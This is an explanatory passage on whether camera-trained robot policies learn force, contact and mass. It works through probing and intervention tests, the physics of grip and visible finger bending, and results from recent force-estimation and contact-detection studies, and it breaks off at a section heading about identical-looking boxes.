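# Whether robot policies trained on one sense learn force, contact and mass

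## What would it mean for a policy to have learned force?

A robot policy is a function that takes a robot's sensor readings, and often a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. The most capable general-purpose policies are now neural networks that learn from recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Most of these networks receive camera images but no touch or force readings. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly among the tasks that recent policies have done. Weight, friction and pressure affect the outcome of all three.

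Researchers disagree about whether a policy forms an internal estimate of forces and masses or relies on visible features that happened to accompany them in training. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in a familiar kitchen but different behaviour in an unfamiliar one, so the answer affects how far anyone should trust such a robot with a new object.

### Learning from demonstrations

The usual training method is imitation. A person performs the task through the robot, often with a joystick, a headset or a second arm whose motion the robot copies, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Training then adjusts the network until, given a recorded image, it outputs the movement the person made next. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (Xie and Correll, 2025) describes this form of imitation, called behaviour cloning, as supervised learning that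 maps states to an expert's actions, and says it is very brittle outside the training set. A difference between the conditions in training and in use is called a distribution shift.

This procedure does not reward the network for being right about physics. An internal estimate of a cup's mass lowers the training error only to the extent that it helps predict the demonstrator's next movement. Any visible feature that predicts the movement equally well lowers the error just as much.

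A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network pretrained on images and text and then trained on robot demonstrations. The first was RT-2, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind. Kadam and Parsa write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] contains the camera images Iₜ at time t, the instruction ℓₜ and proprioception qₜ, the robot's readings of its own body. The output Aₜ is a "chunk" of several future actions. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), proprioception consists of quantities such as the positions of the hand and base and the state of the gripper, which describe where the robot is but not how hard it is pushing.

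Most VLAs act only on the current moment. Long histories take computing time to process, and policies trained on them can pick up cues with no causal connection to the right action, as Kadam and Parsa note. World-action models, a newer and related type, learn to predict both how the scene will change and which action to take.

Most of the training data does not include forces. *Just Add Force for Delicate Robot Policies* (2024) lists hand and gripper positions, images of the workspace, and language as the typical contents of a recorded trajectory. According to Xie and Correll, even Gemini Robotics had no force data, though Google DeepMind recorded 2,000 to 5,000 episodes on each of six tasks for it over a year. Force data is missing partly because laboratories measure touch in incompatible ways. The 25 touch-based projects in Xie and Correll's survey used 14 different sensor products, and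 about three quarters trained on fewer than 200 demonstrations. By contrast, the vision-language-action model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data.

Force is usually absent from the output as well. Zhang and Deng (2026) explain in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that nearly all of these policies output a position, which a fixed stack of motor controllers converts into force. The policy doesn't observe that conversion or represent it in its output.

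### Momentary forces and lasting properties

A latent physical quantity is one that affects the outcome but is not among the policy's inputs. Some exist only during an interaction, such as whether the fingers are touching the cup, how hard they squeeze it, or how hard a plug presses against the rim of its socket. Others belong to the object and persist from one attempt to the next, such as its mass, centre of mass, fragility and surface friction.

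The grip force needed to hold an object depends on the object's mass and on friction. Suppose two fingers hold a cup of mass m from the sides, each pressing with force N, with a coefficient of friction μ. The cup stays up only if 2μN ≥ mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.5, a 200-gram cup needs about 2 newtons from each finger and a 600-gram cup about 6. If the cup is lifted with an upward acceleration a, m(g + a) replaces mg, which is one reason to lift heavy objects slowly. N must also stay below the force that would damage the cup.

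A policy could respond to momentary contact without representing an object's lasting properties, or the reverse. It could tighten its grip whenever a cup visibly slips without estimating the cup's mass. It could also encode that eggs break without measuring how hard it is squeezing one. Evidence about lasting properties is therefore not necessarily evidence about contact. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026), for example, examines whether VLAs represent lasting properties and adapt to them or merely replay learned motions, which is a separate question from whether they represent momentary contact force.

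Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, offer a definition that covers both. They call a capability physical if the meaning of the task stays fixed while a change in mass, friction, geometry or the robot's own body calls for different actions. For example, "Put the cup on the shelf" means the same thing for a full cup and an empty one, but the right movement differs.

### Three tests

The claim that a policy has learned a hidden quantity becomes checkable once it is split into three tests.

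1. **Information.** The policy's internal activations carry information about the quantity. Researchers check this with a probe, a small and usually linear model that they train to read the quantity from the activations. The quantity is decodable if the probe beats a stated baseline.
2. **Use.** The policy's actions depend on that information. Checking this takes an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor with the rest held fixed.
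3. **Broken correlates.** Both results still hold when the quantity's correlates are broken. A correlate is a visible feature that went with the quantity in the training data but does not fix its value.

Much of this comes from philosophy. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse into measurements on language models. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

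Harding measures the information that activations h carry about a property Z as I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy error cannot be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe sets a lower bound on the information. To test whether the system uses this information, the experimenter edits the activations until every plausible probe becomes less certain about Z, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the system does its task worse.

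Neuroscientists distinguish having information from using it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates representations as information, as usable and as used. In the first and loosest sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement because it carries information about it. A state can also hold relevant information in an easily decodable format without affecting behaviour, so a successful probe is weak evidence on its own.

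Whether a representation must be capable of error is more contentious. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) keeps this condition: "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." Harding includes it because misrepresentation explains a system's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Robotics does not need to settle this. The broken-correlate test is an engineering requirement, and it is stricter than Harding's third condition because the policy must stay right in cases where a substitute feature would lead it wrong.

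### The blue cups

Suppose a robot learns to move lidded cups from a counter to a shelf. In its training data, every blue cup weighs 600 grams and every white cup weighs 200 grams, and there are equal numbers of each. The cups look identical except for their color. The demonstrators know the weights, so they close the gripper further on the blue cups, pressing with 8 newtons per finger instead of 3, and lift them more slowly. The policy receives images and an instruction, and learns to do the same.

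A researcher trains a probe to predict "heavy" or "light" from the policy's activations, and it is right every time, so the activations remove the one bit of uncertainty about the mass. When the researcher edits the activations for a white cup to resemble those for a blue one, the robot grips harder and lifts more slowly. By these measures, the policy has information about mass and uses it.

Suppose someone then repaints the cups in colours chosen at random. Colour now carries no information about mass, and the probe does no better than chance. When the robot grips a heavy white cup, the probe predicts "light" and the fingers press with 3 newtons. The cup needs about 6, so it slips. When the robot grips a blue cup that is light, it applies the full 8 newtons, which is harmless if the cup is ceramic but could damage a paper one.

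The earlier results were accurate, but they could be interpreted in two ways. In the training data, "blue" and "heavy" pick out exactly the same cups, so every score for one label is also the score for the other. Neither more probing on those cups nor more editing of activations would help decide between them. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in human vision. Suppose a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged by information alone, it correctly represents "face or face-like object", and its response to an outlet is an error only relative to a task such as recognising other people. The robot's activations likewise represent "blue" correctly for every cup, repainted or not, and they count as wrong about mass only because the robot's task is to lift the cup.

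Failing the policy for misjudging its first grip on a repainted cup would be unfair, because no single image of the closed cup shows its mass and a person would make the same mistake. The person would feel the weight a moment later and correct the grip, but a policy with only a camera has to wait for a visible sign, such as the cup sliding between the fingers. If the slide is visible and the policy's inputs span enough time to show it, a policy that still grips as if the cup were light is relying on colour despite having better evidence.

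Correlations in the real world are seldom this perfect, though simulation comes close. Xu points out that every object in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, has the same density, so an object's mass is a proxy for its size. Training there doesn't require a policy to distinguish mass from size.

### Whether sight is enough

Xie and Correll surveyed 64 experiments on 53 distinct tasks and judged that only a few tasks truly need force, namely pouring, inserting a peg into a hole and handling delicate objects. In their view, imitation-trained policies do not otherwise perform at a level of dynamics where force matters. This is more an informed judgement than a measurement, because only seven of the 25 works reported how large their forces were, and Xie and Correll estimated the rest. The survey also dates from April 2025, and the tasks that researchers attempt have become harder since.

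One of their reasons is that force can be inferred through many channels. *Visual Contact Pressure Estimation for Grippers in the Wild* (2023) describes a system that estimates contact pressure from a single image taken by a camera on the gripper and needs a force sensor only during training. *VISTA* (2026) uses the visible bending of soft fingers in a similar way.

Their other reason is that a robot can control force implicitly. Under impedance control, the arm behaves as if connected by a spring and damper to a target position x_d, with F = Mẍ + Dẋ + K(x − x_d). At rest, only the spring term remains. If the stiffness K is 500 newtons per metre and the target lies one centimetre behind the surface of a whiteboard, the arm presses on the board with 5 newtons. A policy that has copied the target position will therefore press with the right force without estimating force internally.

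People with anaesthetised fingers can eventually complete a manual task using sight and the sense of their own joints, but with severely impaired dexterity. Xie and Correll say this shows how much redundancy the human body has, and they warn against taking it as proof that vision alone is enough for reliable, high-level performance.

The opposing camp holds that the training data lacks the information needed to learn these properties. Chen and colleagues argue that mass, friction and contact geometry cannot be recovered from static images and text at any scale of data, because two objects can look identical and behave differently. This is persuasive about pretraining but weaker against the finished policy, which has also learned from demonstrations in which objects move and slip. Others make the claim about robot data too. According to *Feel the Force* (2025), visual demonstrations alone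 lack the information needed to infer precise contact forces. *FR-VLA* (2026) describes the state of contact in insertion, wiping and pressing as often only partly observable from images, and *ForceLDM* (2026) makes a similar claim about policies that also receive the robot's own state. All three papers present systems that use touch or force sensing, so the claim helps justify their designs. The words "precise" and "partly" do not rule out a camera revealing something about contact, so the two camps disagree less than it first appears.

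A Stanford experiment offers some evidence for each side. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a successor of π0, on 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks and ran 40 trials per task. Without any force input, the policy erased a whiteboard in every trial, but it inserted a key in only 15% of trials and pushed a button until it locked in only 12.5%.

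The team then changed only the training procedure. Models like π0.5 learn to produce actions by removing noise from them, and the new schedule gave more practice on nearly clean actions, where small corrections matter. Success rose to 37.5% on the key and 57.5% on the button, still with no force input. Adding a force sensor's readings raised the rates to 60% and 75%. So some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of force sensing came from imprecise movement, while others persisted until the policy had a force signal.

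The perfect score on the whiteboard does not show whether π0.5 inferred the state of contact from the images or copied a path that pressed on the board whenever the board was where the demonstrations had put it. Chen and colleagues argue that robot benchmarks in general have this problem, because a success rate cannot distinguish physical generalisation from a close match between the test and the training data.

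## How much can a camera reveal about force, mass and friction?

A force is visible in an image only if it moves or bends something, and how far depends on stiffness. A force F shortens a spring of stiffness k by x = F/k. A gripper's fingers behave roughly like springs if they bend only a little.

Suppose a finger presses on an object with 5 newtons while a nearby camera films it at 0.2 millimetres per pixel. A soft finger with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre bends by 10 millimetres, or 50 pixels, which is easy to see. A hard finger on a hard object might have a stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre and move only 5 micrometres, or 0.025 of a pixel. One pixel of movement therefore corresponds to 0.1 newtons on the soft finger and 200 newtons on the hard one. Software can locate a sharp edge to a fraction of a pixel, but a moving robot arm shakes by much more than 5 micrometres, which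 would mask the hard finger's movement.

Many robot cameras are further away. In *Im2Contact*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to locate contacts from a camera overlooking a table. With the camera 1.2 metres away, one pixel covers roughly 3 millimetres (supplementary page, *Simulated Training Data Generation*). At that scale, the soft finger's bend would span about three pixels, and one pixel would correspond to 1.5 newtons.

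Estimating force from a bend also requires knowing the stiffness, k. A bend of 10 millimetres means 5 newtons if k is 500 newtons per metre and 10 newtons if k is 1,000. This is a good reason to watch the gripper rather than the object, because a laboratory can calibrate the gripper once, while stiffness varies between objects such as a berry and a drinks can.

### What motion leaves out

Even when nothing visibly bends, an object's motion may reveal a force, because the forces on an object add up to its mass times its acceleration. If two fingers hold a box from the left and the right, pressing with forces N₁ and N₂, then N₁ − N₂ = ma along the line between the fingers. When the box is still, the two forces are equal, but a film of a rigid box would look the same whether each force was 1 newton or 20 newtons.

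Roboticists express this with a grasp matrix G, which, as *Interaction Forces and Internal Loads in Parallel Manipulators with Actuation Redundancy* (2026) explains, maps the forces applied to a rigid body to their resultant. For the box, G = [1 −1]. Adding the same amount to both forces does not change the resultant, because G multiplied by (1, 1) is zero. The force combinations that G maps to zero form its null space, which for the box is the squeeze. *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) describes a controller that acts only on these internal forces, so it can tighten the grip on a slipping object without pushing the object anywhere. A film of the object's motion cannot show a change in force that leaves the motion the same.

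Even a force sensor in the robot's wrist doesn't always reveal how force is divided between the gripper's fingers. Kim and colleagues point out that a sensor directly behind the gripper's midpoint gives the same reading whether 10 newtons act on one finger or 5 newtons act on each.

*Towards Force Sensing from Vision*, a 2015 paper on human hands, estimates finger forces from motion when the object's shape and physical properties are known in advance. Its method tracks a hand and an object with a colour-and-depth camera, computes the object's accelerations, and solves for the smallest set of finger forces that would explain them. Choosing the smallest set is an assumption, because a harder squeeze would explain the same motion equally well. The paper reports that its inferred forces agreed with sensor measurements of people grasping objects. That agreement must depend partly on regularities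 in how hard people grip, since the motion alone sets only a lower limit on the forces.

Friction is easier to see than mass. A block of mass m sliding to rest on a level table is slowed by a friction force μmg, so it decelerates at μmg/m = μg. If a camera measures a deceleration of 2.45 metres per second squared, the coefficient of friction μ is 0.25. Because the mass cancels, a 100-gram block and a 10-kilogram block with the same coefficient slow at the same rate on film. To get the mass, an experimenter would have to push the moving block forward with a known force F, measure its acceleration a, and calculate m = F/(a + μg).

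A calibrated camera measures only lengths and times, which cannot be combined to give a kilogram. Its measurements are enough to calculate an acceleration, the ratio of two masses when one object hits another, or, given g, a coefficient of friction, which has no units. Calculating an actual mass or force also requires a quantity from outside the video whose units include mass, such as the known stiffness of a finger, the known force of a push, or an assumed density.

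Even a robot that measures force may not make the movements needed to separate weight from friction. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) studies robots that learn the physics of doors, lids and drawers by pushing them. Suppose a part resists slow upward motion with 6 newtons. Motion in that direction gives only the sum of weight and friction. Mabrok proves that when the data cannot separate two quantities, a Bayesian's beliefs about how to divide them remain unchanged. If the robot then slowly lowers the part and must still hold it up with 2 newtons, it can calculate that the weight is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 newtons and the friction is (6 − 2)/2 = 2 newtons. A robot that had attributed all 6 newtons to friction would have prepared to push down with 6 newtons, an error of 8 newtons, or twice the weight.

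### The sealed carton

Before a robot touches a sealed carton, the carton can look the same to a camera whether it weighs 30 grams or 300 grams. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, the holding condition 2μN ≥ mg requires each of two fingers to press with at least 0.29 newtons on the light carton and 2.94 newtons on the heavy one.

If the two masses are equally likely, a guess of c grams has an expected squared error of ½(30 − c)² + ½(300 − c)². This is smallest at c = 165, so the best guess by this measure is always wrong by 135 grams. A larger network or a million more photographs would not improve the guess. A grip based on 165 grams presses with about 1.62 newtons, so it drops the heavy carton and squeezes the light one more than five times as hard as necessary.

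A policy's activations cannot contain more information about a hidden quantity, such as mass, than its inputs do. Let Z be the hidden quantity, o everything the policy has received, and h activations computed from o. Then I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; o), by the data-processing inequality. For the carton, Z has one bit of uncertainty and o carries no information about it, so no probe on any layer of any network can predict Z better than chance, which is 50%.

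Training can teach a network how common each mass is. If nine cartons in ten are light, the best guess falls to 57 grams and the average error also falls, but the guess is still the same for light and heavy cartons. This kind of background knowledge can help. In Mabrok's simulations, a vision-language model used pictures of parts to propose what physical properties they might have. The robot started from these proposals and corrected them by touch. On objects with unusual physics, the proposals raised success from 353 of 400 episodes to between 378 and 383.

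The inequality also doesn't explain why the inputs carry information. A red label on every heavy carton would put the full bit into o, just as the blue paint did for the cups. So the limit can rule out a claim but can't confirm one. It is still useful as a warning, because if a probe predicts the mass of supposedly identical cartons before the robot has touched them, the photographs differ somewhere.

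### What the lift adds

A video that includes the lift can reveal more about mass than a single image taken before contact. Suppose the robot presses with 1 newton per finger and raises its hand. The light carton comes up, but the heavy one stays on the counter while the fingers slide past it. Two frames of the video are then enough to tell which carton is which.

At 4 newtons per finger, though, both cartons rise, and the two videos look the same if the fingers are stiff and the arm follows its path accurately. The mass may still affect the arm's motors and the small gap between commanded and actual position, but the video shows neither. If a demonstrator always grips firmly, the cartons never slip, so the recordings lack that clue to their weight.

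Soft fingers make the difference in weight visible because they sag under load. If the two fingers together have a vertical stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the light carton pulls them down by 0.6 millimetres and the heavy one by 5.9. At 0.2 millimetres per pixel, that is 3 pixels for the light carton and 29 for the heavy one, so the difference is visible in a single frame of the lift. This matters because most vision-language-action models act on the current image alone.

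In *A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System*, Zuo, Yang and Chua (2026) had a soft gripper hold a 100-gram weight and turn through a full circle and back, so that gravity loaded first one finger and then the other. From camera images, their system estimated the difference between the two finger forces with a typical error of 0.12 newtons under good light, which is the weight of about 12 grams. An error of that size would not prevent telling the two cartons apart.

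Knowing the recent history also helps with soft fingers. Zuo and colleagues found larger errors while the gripper was opening than while it was closing, which they attribute to the rubbery material responding slowly. With such a delay, the same shape can correspond to different forces, depending on what happened a moment earlier.

### Reading force from bent fingers

Several groups have trained networks to estimate force from images, using readings from a real sensor as training labels. Collins, Grady and Kemp (2022), in *Force/Torque Sensing for Soft Grippers using an External Camera*, mounted a fisheye camera above a gripper with rubber fingertips on flexible steel strips. With a force sensor between the gripper and the wrist, they collected about two hours of data while a person steered the robot through offices, a laboratory and a home. The network predicted three components of force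 and three of torque from a single image.

In the home, which was kept for testing, the network's error was 1.69 newtons, against 1.94 for an estimate from the motors' effort and 2.41 for always guessing the average. The network's estimate is useful, but it left much of the variation unexplained. A softer pneumatic gripper did better, with an error of 0.81 newtons against 1.39 for guessing the average. The comparison between grippers is loose, because a person held the pneumatic one by a handle and it was tested in an office, but the difference is in the direction that x = F/k predicts.

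Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, simplified force prediction by removing most of each image before it reached the network. Their gripper has 3D-printed "Fin Ray" fingers, flexible wedges with internal ribs that bend around whatever they press. They pushed it against 19 differently shaped shells on a force sensor for 47.5 minutes in total. For each image, a segmentation model first isolates the gripper from the object and background. A filter then reduces this cut-out to its edges, and a further step trims the outermost pixel so that the cut-out's boundary does not create an artificial edge. A network maps what remains, mostly the pattern of ribs, to the force along one axis.

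In three test recordings, the camera-based force estimate was off by an average of 0.91 newtons. An estimate from the gripper's motor current was off by 4.20 newtons and was often substantial when there was almost no force. The test covered only 442 frames, or about 15 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The motor-current estimate also used a simple linear formula, so the test is weak evidence about how well a more careful model of the motor could do.

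Zuo and colleagues replaced most of the learning with mechanics. A network trained on 300 labelled frames marks 15 points on each finger, and a simulator searches for the force that would bend a digital copy of the finger until its points match the marked ones. The simulator also requires the location of contact, which the camera often cannot see, so the system reconstructs the object in three dimensions, estimates its position, and computes where it overlaps the finger. The root-mean-square error was 0.23 newtons while the gripper closed and 0.48 newtons over the whole grasp. This measure weights large mistakes more heavily than the plain average used by Chen, Wu and colleagues, so the two sets of results cannot be used to rank the systems.

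The system's errors have physical explanations. The finger is stiffer near its base, so it bends less visibly there, and the system underestimated large forces. With a 35-millimetre cylinder, the error was 1.21 newtons near the base and 0.24 newtons at the middle of the finger. Near the tip, large objects hid some of the marked points, and the system overestimated the force. Using the wrong contact location caused even larger errors. When the researchers set the simulator's contact location near the base for a contact that was near the tip, the error rose from about 0.2 to 5.9 newtons.

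The acceptable error depends on the object. In one demonstration, the system lifted a potato chip with 5 newtons of force, and the chip broke at 5.43. That 0.43-newton margin was slightly less than the average error over a whole grasp.

According to Chen, Wu and colleagues, *Forces for Free*, a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues, estimated contact force from images of a tendon-driven hand that Zhu's team had optimised to make force observable. In this line of research, cameras generally succeed at estimating force when engineers give the robot a springy part that visibly moves under load.

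*EgoPHI* (Ilic, Schuchert and colleagues, 2026) estimates forces between hands and objects from a 3D model of the object and one image from a wearable camera. On the dataset used for training, its errors were about 4 newtons for the hand and 4.4 for the object.

These figures are hard to interpret because no one had measured the forces in the training videos, so the researchers computed the correct answers with a simulator. It placed virtual springs between the recorded hand and object shapes. The force at each point was proportional to how far the point lay inside a contact zone, and every spring had the same stiffness. Two hands in the same pose therefore get the same label, even if one is crushing the object and the other is barely holding it. A network could match these labels perfectly without learning anything about how hard a hand squeezes. Ilic and colleagues acknowledge that the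 fixed stiffness limits accuracy on soft or uneven materials, and that the model cannot make the forces balance without the object's mass.

They also built a cube and a cylinder that measure touch through light escaping from clear acrylic, and recorded eight people handling them. The errors were 0.48 newtons on the cube and 1.35 on the cylinder. These errors are lower partly because the forces were gentler. Simulated forces averaged about 1.6 newtons on the cube and 1.0 on the cylinder. If those averages are on the same scale as the errors, the error on the cylinder was larger than the average force.

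### Touching or nearly touching

It is often no easier to tell from camera images whether two things touch than how hard they press, because a gap can close without any visible change. Kim and colleagues note that a gap of a few millimetres probably cannot be seen in a single image from an ordinary viewpoint.

The task was to mark where an object in the robot's hand touches its surroundings. The system was trained in simulation, where every contact is known, and tested on a real arm. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of reported contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that are reported, and runs from 0 to 1. The full system scored 0.56 in simulation and 0.53 on the real robot. It can locate a contact in the image about half the time, far less reliably than a touch sensor.

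The network received optical flow, a map of how each part of the image moves between frames, to capture the motion that contact often causes. Optical flow helped in individual scenes with a sliding can or a tilting box, but the overall score on the real robot was 0.53 with or without it. Adding the arm's own force readings raised the score from 0.56 to 0.60 in simulation but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.50 on the real robot, because joint friction and calibration errors corrupted the readings.

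In *NoContactNoWorries*, Patil, Das and colleagues (2026) predicted only whether each of four fingertips was touching an object as a robot hand rotated it. The camera was on the wrist, and on the real hand a fingertip counted as touching when the force on it exceeded 0.1 newtons. A network given only images scored 0.55 to 0.66 in simulation and 0.34 to 0.48 on the real hand, depending on the object. Adding the actual and commanded joint positions raised the real-hand scores to between 0.71 and 0.84.

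If a fingertip touches the object half the time, a detector that always predicts "touching" gets an F1 score of 0.67. Compared with that baseline, the images alone may have revealed very little about contact on the real hand. Much of the difficulty came from the object hiding the fingertips. In one simulated test, contact points were out of sight in about 61% of frames.

Poor results like these do not prove that the images lack the information. The researchers used a fixed image encoder that others had built to separate objects, and it may have discarded faint signs of contact. A successful estimator shows that the images contain at least the information it recovers, but only an argument like the one about the carton can show that information is missing.

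When Patil and colleagues gave the network images and joint positions from one moment instead of eight consecutive ones, its real-world scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.69. Contact and near-contact can look identical in a single frame but different a quarter of a second later, when the object either has moved with the finger or hasn't.

### New objects, views and lighting

An estimator that works only in the laboratory where it was trained may be relying on features of that laboratory. The comparisons below show how well estimators work when conditions change. Higher F1 scores and lower errors in newtons are better.

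| Estimator | Change in conditions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, full system | Simulation to real robot | F1 0.56 | F1 0.53 |
| Kim and colleagues, plain depth network | Simulation to real robot | F1 0.55 | F1 0.38 |
| Patil and colleagues, images and joint positions | Simulation to real hand, unfamiliar object (letter R) | F1 0.87 | F1 0.74 |
| Patil and colleagues, images only | Simulation to real hand, unfamiliar object (letter R) | F1 0.55 | F1 0.36 |
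| Patil and colleagues, images only | Contact point visible to hidden | F1 0.79 | F1 0.51 |
| Ilic and colleagues, hand forces | Training dataset to new dataset | 4.03 N | 5.16 N |
| Ilic and colleagues, object forces | Training dataset to new dataset | 4.42 N | 3.88 N |
| Zuo and colleagues, held weight | Extra lamp to no lamp | 0.12 N | 0.28 N |

The two rows from Kim and colleagues are the most instructive. In simulation, the plain network and the full system scored almost the same, and the plain network's training error was close to zero. On the real robot, the plain network's score fell by nearly a third. It marked contacts between a background box and the table, and classified near misses as touches. The researchers suspected that it had learned spurious correlates. Cropping the image around the robot's hand helped most, which removed much of the scene where such correlates could be.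 Without the crop, the otherwise complete system scored only 0.41.

Zuo and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a network for comparison, following the *Forces for Free* pattern. The network took ten consecutive images as input and was trained on almost three and a half hours of video of a cylinder and a cube. It was accurate on those two objects but lost much of its accuracy on an asymmetric object it had not seen. The mechanical model stayed accurate, presumably because a finger bends according to the same laws whatever it is holding. But when the upside-down gripper blocked the room's light, the depth measurements got worse and the model's error more than doubled.

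### Why an ordinary policy may miss it

These systems show that images can contain information about force and contact, at least with soft fingers and a clear view, but not that a policy trained by imitation learns to use it. Most of the estimators were trained to predict the hidden quantity, and Zuo and colleagues supplied a mechanical model of the finger to compute it. An ordinary policy is trained only to reproduce the demonstrator's movements. Chen, Wu and colleagues also simplified the images by erasing everything except the gripper, and Kim and colleagues cropped theirs to the hand. A policy usually gets the whole scene, often at reduced resolution. Shrinking a 640-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels reduces the light carton's 3-pixel sag to about 1 pixel.

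The plain depth network was trained to predict the exact location of every contact, yet it still seems to have learned substitutes for contact that failed on a real robot. Training a policy without contact labels does even less to make it learn contact itself.

However, a person who steers a robot without force feedback also works mostly by sight. If that person closes the gripper until the fingers visibly bend and then stops, the bend determines the recorded action, and a policy has to detect the bend to copy the action. This would help a policy learn force from images where the demonstrator also judged force by sight, but not where the demonstrator relied on knowing what was in the carton.

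### Choosing an action by its predicted force

Chen, Wu and colleagues next tested whether visual force estimates can improve a robot's performance. They recorded 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran their estimator on every frame to pair each recorded action with an estimated force. They then trained a policy to generate actions and their corresponding forces together. The policy received images from a wrist camera and a side camera, plus the position of the hand and the state of the gripper.

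At each step, the robot draws 32 action-force pairs from the policy. It compares each predicted force with a target that the researchers chose from the demonstrations, and carries out the action whose force is closest. In one example with an empty drinks can, the 32 forces ranged from 4.45 to 6.36 newtons, and the robot took the action paired with 4.45. The policy predicts these forces itself, and the visual estimator was used only to label the training data.

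The comparison used the same trained policy but drew a single pair and ignored its force. Over 15 trials per task, selection raised success from 0% to 73.3% at berry picking, from 46.7% to 86.7% at grasping the can, from 26.7% to 73.3% at inserting a plug, and from 6.7% to 46.7% at tilting a metal plate upright. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for berry picking with selection is wide, from about 48% to 89%. The interval without selection ends at about 20%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference on that task.

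It is less certain whether the selection depends on force. In the can example, the forces had a standard deviation of 0.69 newtons, which is less than the estimator's average error of 0.91. The ranking could still be right if the errors shift the estimates for similar images in the same direction. But the chosen can action was also the one with the lowest force, and a rule such as "take the action that closes the gripper least" might have chosen similar actions without using force. Running that rule on the same 32 candidates would be an easy way to check.

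The researchers supplied the target force for each task, so the robot did not work out how fragile a berry is. They list choosing the force automatically as future work. The robot also did not run the estimator during the task, so it could not correct a bad prediction by watching its fingers bend.

The single-draw result may be more telling than the selection result. The policy had trained on force labels, could see its own soft fingers, and produced a force value with every action. The success of the selection implies that its 32 candidates usually included some gentle enough for a berry. But when the policy drew only one action and nothing compared the force with a target, it failed all 15 times.

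## Does force reach the policy through joint positions and recorded commands?

Many policies described as vision-only receive more than images. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "vision-only" to mean without tactile input, and their policy still receives proprioceptive readings. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, π0.5 receives these readings as text in its prompt, while GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, passes them directly to the part of the network that generates actions. *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) notes that other policies omit them.

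The difference matters because joint positions can reveal a force that no camera can see.

### The arm as a spring

An arm under spring-like control presses with a force F ≈ K(x_d − x), where K is the stiffness, x_d is the commanded position and x is the position the hand has reached. Suppose K is 800 newtons per metre and the commanded position is 5 millimetres below the surface of a table. The table stops the hand at the surface, so the hand presses with about 800 × 0.005 = 4 newtons. Anyone who knows these three values can calculate the force without a touch sensor.

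In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked this by pressing a low-cost arm against a digital scale. In every direction they tested, the force rose almost in proportion to the gap between the commanded and reached positions. But the ratio of force to gap, or stiffness, depended heavily on the arm's pose. Vertically, it was 1,709 newtons per metre with the arm drawn in and 328 with the arm stretched out, so a gap of 5 millimetres meant 8.5 newtons in one pose and 1.6 in the other. A policy that receives the arm's pose could learn to correct for this from data.

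A policy needs both the commanded and the reached position to calculate the gap between them. Many policies receive only the reached position, and a policy that acts only on its current observation has no record of its last command.

The gripper is a partial exception because its command is easy to guess. Park, In and colleagues (2026) found in *ManiPhysicsBench* that the gripper commands of public vision-language-action models cluster near fully open and fully closed, which fits training labels that record only "open" or "close". A gripper that has received a close command but stops with its fingers 60 millimetres apart is holding something. *DISF* (2025) uses this to score grasps. The robot closes its gripper again and waits one second, and the grasp counts as a success if the fingers are still more than 3 millimetres apart.

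The gripper's opening shows whether it is touching an object and how wide that object is. When commanded to close fully, a spring-like gripper squeezes a wide object harder than a narrow one, however fragile either is, until the motor reaches its limit.

### When the gap misleads

Friction in the joints and gears can cause a gap even without contact, by stopping the hand short of its target. If that friction amounts to 2 newtons at the hand, a controller with a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre can leave a gap of 2.5 millimetres. A 5-millimetre gap could then correspond to a contact force anywhere from 2 to 6 newtons, depending on which way the friction acts.

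Delay can also look like force. A hand that moves at 0.2 metres per second and responds 50 milliseconds late trails its command by 10 millimetres, which would look like a force of 8 newtons. Gravity also pulls an arm below its target unless the controller compensates for it. Xu, Zheng and colleagues recorded large changes in the gap between commanded and actual position during fast movements through free air.

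With some controllers, the spring law can't reliably give the force from the gap between commanded and measured positions. An integral term increases the push for as long as an error persists, so against a rigid table the force keeps growing while the gap stays at 5 millimetres. A very stiff controller can make the gap too small to measure reliably, since at 100,000 newtons per metre, a force of 4 newtons corresponds to a gap of 0.04 millimetres. A controller that regulates force directly can apply force without a position gap.

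Force can also reach the policy through motor current, which is roughly proportional to the motor's torque. *FILIC* (2025) compared policies with different inputs in simulation. Those given images and the hand's measured position succeeded in 68% of trials. Adding joint torque raised this to 80%, and adding an estimate of the force at the hand raised it to 90%. The measured position without the command evidently lacked some useful information.

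### Sorting boxes that look the same

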